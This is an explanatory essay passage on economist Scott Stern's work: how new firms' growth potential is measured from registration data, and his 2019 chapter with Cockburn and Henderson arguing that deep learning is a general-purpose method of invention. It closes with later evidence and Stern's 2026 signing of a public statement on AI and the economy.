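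### Measuring the quality of new firms

Counting new businesses is a poor way to tell whether a region is getting more fast-growing firms, because most new businesses are shops, contractors and consultancies whose owners never meant them to become large. Jorge Guzman, another of Stern's former students, worked with Stern on a measure that separates fast-growing firms from the rest.

They used the public records that a business creates when it registers. A founder who hopes to raise venture capital will usually form a corporation and often registers it in Delaware, whose company law investors know well. Local businesses more often carry the owner's name. Early patents and trademarks are further signs of ambition. Guzman and Stern checked which of these features had been common among older firms that went on to a stock-market listing or a valuable acquisition within six years, and used them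 to give every new firm a probability $\theta$ of doing the same. They call this *entrepreneurial quality*. For a region with $N$ new firms in a given year,

$$\text{expected successes} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i = N \times \bar{\theta}$$

so a region can do well by having many new firms or by having better ones. Dividing the actual number of successes by the expected number then gives an idea of how well the region helps promising firms grow.

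Guzman and Stern (2020), in *The State of American Entrepreneurship*, applied this approach to 32 states from 1988 to 2014. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a 2026 Bloomberg column, the data covered 28 million registrations in states that produced 81% of US economic output. Only 0.07% of the firms went public or were acquired in a meaningful deal within six years, and more than a third of those were in the 1% that Guzman and Stern had rated highest. The 0.07% figure presumably covers only firms registered by 2008, because later ones were less than six years old in 2014.

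Out of 100,000 typical firms, 70 succeed in this sense. The 1,000 top-rated firms supply at least 23 of them, a success rate of about 2.3%. That is about 33 times the average and about 50 times the rate among the other 99,000. But about 98% of the top-rated firms still do not succeed, so the measure is much more useful for judging a region than any one company. The registration details are also only signs of a founder's plans, so a restaurant would not grow faster by moving its registration to Delaware.

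Government figures showed a long decline in the rate at which Americans started businesses. Guzman and Stern found that, adjusted for quality, new business formation had instead risen and fallen with the economy and the capital markets. By 2014 it was near record levels relative to the size of the economy, according to SciTechDaily, which named Silicon Valley, the Boston area and Austin as strong regions and Florida as a weak one. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, however, had found in employment data that very fast-growing young firms became rarer after 2000. Both findings can be right if founders kept starting promising firms but fewer of those firms grew large.

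Since then the number of new businesses has risen sharply. Americans filed 5.6 million business applications in 2025, and filings are up 24% since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to a research note by the trading firm Citadel Securities reported in PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). Growth was strongest in the industries most exposed to AI, but the boom began in 2020, so AI cannot have started it. *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* (Wink, 2026) reports that filings by people working alone have doubled since 2019, while the number of full-time owners is flat and plans to hire are falling.

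The Bloomberg columnist used Guzman and Stern's results to argue, in the words of the headline, that "AI can create start-ups, just not good ones". Stern sounded more positive in a July 2026 comment in the *New York Times*, quoted in MIT News' *America’s Enterprising Spirit Is Booming After Decades-Long Slump*. He said that five years of strong business creation, "both main street and growth-oriented", were "super good news" for the economy. Main-street businesses are shops and local services, so Stern thinks growth-oriented businesses have increased too. The comment does not mention AI.

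AI may also make the measure less reliable. Guzman and Stern estimated it from firms that registered when a good name, a trademark application and a Delaware incorporation took some thought and money. If a founder can now get all three in an afternoon with an AI assistant, more weak firms will look like strong ones by this measure. The first companies founded after ChatGPT's launch will not reach the six-year mark until late 2028.

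## How Stern came to write on AI, and what he has said since 2017

In September 2017 Cockburn, Henderson and Stern presented a paper on AI at an NBER conference in Toronto. The NBER issued it as a working paper in March 2018, and it became a chapter of the conference volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2019. The three do not explain what drew them to the subject, but their earlier work suggests an answer. Stern's advisers Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had developed the theory of general-purpose technologies. With Cockburn and Henderson, Stern had studied how drug companies changed the way they looked for medicines, and the chapter opens with a company that hoped to change it again. Stern had also studied access to research tools in his work on patents, cell collections and mice, some of which the chapter cites in discussing data. He also had a personal link to the volume,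 since Gans was one of its three editors.

### A method of invention

The opening example is about Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict how candidate drug molecules would behave. A *neural network* is a program that turns inputs into outputs using adjustable weights. During training, it compares its outputs with the right answers and changes the weights to reduce the error. *Deep learning* uses networks with many layers. A network trained on many past experiments can estimate how an untested molecule will behave, so chemists need to test only the promising ones. No drug found this way had reached the market when the chapter came out, but the chapter's argument does not depend on whether Atomwise succeeded.

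The argument starts from a 1957 study of hybrid corn by Zvi Griliches. Breeders had mostly worked on better ways of self-fertilising corn before they developed double-cross hybridisation. In this method, they cross four inbred lines in pairs and then cross the two offspring to get a more vigorous plant. Breeders in another district can start from other lines and get a hybrid suited to their own soil and climate. Because the method could produce many varieties, Griliches called it the invention of a method of inventing.

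This matters because, in the growth equation that Stern had used with Furman and Porter, a new product adds only once to the stock of knowledge $A$. A new method of invention raises $\delta$, the productivity of researchers, and so adds to the flow of ideas every year. Suppose a laboratory makes ten discoveries a year. One extra discovery would bring its total after ten years to 101, while a method that makes its researchers 20% more productive would bring it to 120.

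Some methods of invention are useful in only one field. The Oncomouse, for example, changed cancer research but had no use in aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues therefore ask both whether a technology is a method of invention and whether it is general-purpose.

| | Not general-purpose | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
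| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms for reading brain scans | Deep learning |

An industrial robot in a car factory repeats a programmed task, often inside a cage. A robot that can sense and react to its surroundings could work in many more places, but it mostly helps to produce things and seldom to discover them. Brain-scan algorithms gave neuroscience a new way of doing research but have little use elsewhere. Deep learning might offer a new way of doing research in almost any field with enough data. The chapter's closest comparison is the optical lens, which was useful in spectacles but had much larger effects through the microscope and the telescope.

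The chapter's categories have stayed in use longer than its examples. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) shortens the name to "general method of invention". In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) apply both categories to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They explain that some innovations raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated, while general-purpose technologies and methods of invention have long-lasting effects.

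### What they expected to happen

Stern and his co-authors thought faster discovery could eventually matter more for growth than AI's near-term effects on jobs. They also expected a general-purpose method of invention to disrupt labour markets more severely in the short run than an ordinary general-purpose technology would.

AI would affect research jobs too, because much research is a costly search. Suppose a laboratory pays $100 to test a molecule, while a neural network costs $2 million to build and almost nothing to run. Testing 10,000 molecules costs $1 million, so the network is not worth building. Testing a million costs $100 million, so the network is far cheaper. Laboratories would therefore spend more on data and software and less on skilled staff, and would attempt searches that were previously too expensive. Newcomers could enter a field easily if its data and algorithms were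 free. But Cockburn and colleagues worried that scientists would see less reason to master a specialty, and that replacing skilled technical staff could "break science" in some fields by removing the jobs that make long training worthwhile.

They also thought science might lose some understanding, because a network can predict well without giving a theory of why its predictions are right. In their example, a deep learning system trained on X-ray images quickly finds the double helix of DNA, but it would probably still take a person with broad knowledge of biology to notice that the structure suggests how living things pass on their traits.

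Their main policy concern was data. The basic algorithms of deep learning were public, but the data needed to train them often belonged to companies. A company that entered a market early could collect more data, make better predictions, attract more customers and so collect still more data. Others would race to do the same. For instance, if five drug companies each held test results on 200,000 different compounds, each would train its network on a fifth of their combined results. They would also have to pay to repeat one another's tests.

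Cockburn and colleagues proposed policies to encourage public bodies and companies to be transparent and to share core datasets, which resembles what biological resource centres do for cell lines. They also asked for ways to replicate results and for rules on credit, since even academics gain less from sharing data than science as a whole does. They asked whether a record of someone's travel should belong to that person or to the ride-sharing company, but they did not say who should own the data.

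### Mitchell's objection

The volume also printed a response, *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, by Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto. Mitchell (2019) pointed out that machine learning is a sophisticated kind of mimicry, because it finds what has worked and exploits it. AI might therefore be as good for imitation as for innovation. For example, a news aggregator uses machine learning to pick stories for each reader. Readers value the service, but some publishers have said that it infringes their copyright.

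Inventors usually need less patent and copyright protection if AI makes innovation cheaper, because they have smaller costs to recover, but they usually need more if it makes copying cheaper. Stern's framework for start-ups also suggests that easier copying increases the need for protection, because a founder who can no longer prevent copying has less reason to show an idea to an incumbent.

Mitchell agreed that access to data was critical but saw a difficulty with sharing it. Innovations made with AI also produce data, as Google's search engine did by attracting users. Mitchell compared such a product to a hammer that needs nails and also makes them. Forcing the product's owner to share the data helps rivals but lowers the reward for using the product. Sharing may also intrude on privacy.

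The first difficulty is probably more serious for some companies than for others, depending on how they get their data. A search engine records what people click on as a by-product of its business and would keep doing so under a sharing rule. A drug company that pays for every laboratory test might run fewer if competitors could see the results. The study of engineered mice doesn't help much here, because academics had made the mice. A rule that covers publicly funded data first would avoid much of the problem.

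### The evidence from papers and patents

Cockburn and colleagues described their argument as "largely speculative" and looked for evidence in publications and US patents. They used keywords to sort both into learning, robotics and symbolic systems (programs that reason by following logical rules). This gave them 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 patents from 1990 to 2014. About 61% of the publications were on learning, but robotics had the most patents.

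If deep learning is general-purpose, research on it should spread well beyond computer science. By 2015 nearly two-thirds of all AI publications were in other fields. Learning publications in those fields had more than doubled in seven years and made up almost half of the total. Most of the increase that began in 2009 came from outside the United States. The growth varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Learning, 2004–06 | Learning, 2013–15 | Robotics, 2004–06 | Robotics, 2013–15 |
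|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurology | 271 | 970 | 31 | 139 |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 69 | 83 |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 33 | 65 |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 36 | 225 |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 52 | 122 |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | 45 | 80 |

The figures for 2015 are partly estimates, because the data stopped in September and Stern and his co-authors scaled up the first nine months.

Medicine and biology fit the chapter's hypothesis well, but the hypothesis does not predict the results in four other fields. Robotics grew by a larger percentage than learning in neurology, materials science, physics and mathematics, mostly from small bases. In physics and mathematics, it also added more papers than learning did.

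The keywords are also a weakness. The list for robotics includes "computer vision", although deep learning's best-known early success was in recognising images. "Natural language processing" is listed under symbolic systems, the branch that Stern and his co-authors expected to matter least. Both choices probably made learning look smaller than it was. But the learning list includes "neural networks" and "decision-making", which brain researchers also use when they are not writing about AI, so some of the increase in neurology, the largest in the table, may have nothing to do with deep learning. Stern and his co-authors tried other keywords and got much the same set of publications, but it is unclear whether they changed these ones.

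Even perfect counts would support only the claim that deep learning is general-purpose, by showing that scientists in many fields took it up. *Deep Learning in Science* later found trends in line with this claim, though with large differences between scientific areas. But a biologist who publishes a paper using a neural network may have made the discovery no faster or more cheaply than before. To show that deep learning is also a powerful method of invention, one would have to measure what researchers achieve with it for a given amount of time and money.

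### How the argument looks in 2026

The chapter described the AI of 2017 as narrow. Its examples were recognising faces, playing Go and picking up an object, each of which needed a lot of human planning. That description was fair then but is now out of date, since a single leading model can write software, prove theorems and discuss medical research. The chapter was also wrong about where progress would come from, because it grouped language with symbolic systems. Neural networks have since transformed work with language, so the chapter was right about the promise of deep learning.

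General models also weaken part of the argument about data. The chapter assumed that a company would train a system for one field on data from that field, but researchers in many fields can now use the same model. Private data still matters for questions whose answers are not in public text, such as how thousands of unpublished compounds behaved in the laboratory.

Economists now have a better account of what limits the gains. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that they depend on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones is one of Stern's two successors at the NBER's innovation policy group. A simple case, less general than Jones's model, illustrates the effect of bottlenecks. If the stages of a project have to follow one another, and AI speeds up a share $s$ of the original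 work by a factor of $a$, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes about half as long. Making AI a million times as fast would hardly shorten it further. If AI does 90% of the work 100 times as fast, the project takes about a ninth as long.

Drug discovery has this problem. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into choosing a question, having an idea, producing a design and testing it. AI is very good at searching through possible designs, such as the roughly $10^{60}$ molecules that might be drugs. But clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. A company like Atomwise speeds up the search, but the trials may take as long as ever. The chapter discussed the cost of search at length but barely covered the cost of testing.

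Evidence from companies gives the chapter some support. If AI makes research more rewarding, one would expect firms that adopt it to spend more on research. Acharya, Shao and Xu find that these firms do increase their spending on research and development, but not their capital expenditure, and that they have higher productivity and market value. They estimate that these firms raise productivity across the economy by about 1.5% in a typical year after adoption.

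### Stern's own statements

Little of this later evidence is Stern's, and he appears to have made few public statements on AI since the chapter. He sits on an expert panel that votes on statements about business and policy for MIT Sloan Management Review. As of November 2025, none of the 20 votes on his page was about AI. The closest was on whether antitrust policy should do more to limit large technology platforms, and he neither agreed nor disagreed. He wanted antitrust authorities to promote competition among platforms much more actively, but thought that privacy, misinformation and the distortions caused by advertising needed separate regulation. He was also neutral on whether California's privacy law would undermine targeted advertising, and expected the law to change the methods of targeting more than the amount.

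In July 2026 Stern signed "We Must Act Now", a short public statement on AI and the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names four organisers: Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Agrawal had co-edited the volume containing the 2019 chapter. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed when the release came out. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

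MIT Sloan lists Stern among the signatories from the school. Ethier's (2026) count in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, made on the day of release, omits him, but it also omits Simon Johnson, another professor on MIT Sloan's list. Henderson, who wrote the chapter with Stern and a third author, is in Ethier's count, so at least two of the three signed.

The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as big gains in living standards. It says economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it to complement people and benefit society. It does not propose any particular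 law or tax.

Axios points out that this vagueness helped the organisers get signatures from across the political spectrum. Signatories can therefore want quite different things. Daron Acemoglu of MIT says that AI developers should turn away from artificial general intelligence, which he regards as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. Stern's signature does not commit him to that view, to a forecast of mass unemployment or to slowing AI down. Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia's Darden business school, currently on leave at the AI company Anthropic. The school describes the statement as reflecting its signatories' individual views and as one contribution to an unsettled debate (UVA Darden, 2026).

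The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers were being urged to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. His objection is stronger against the statement's call for guardrails than against its call for research. The 2019 chapter had already called for research on how policy should respond, and for new institutions to promote competition and data sharing. Nothing in the statement implies that Stern has changed his mind since then.

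When the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared in 2019 that companies should serve more than their shareholders, Stern told MIT Sloan Management Review that the declaration lacked "any meaningful commitment device" and was unlikely to help workers. He thought helping them would take changes in the law and in how companies are governed.
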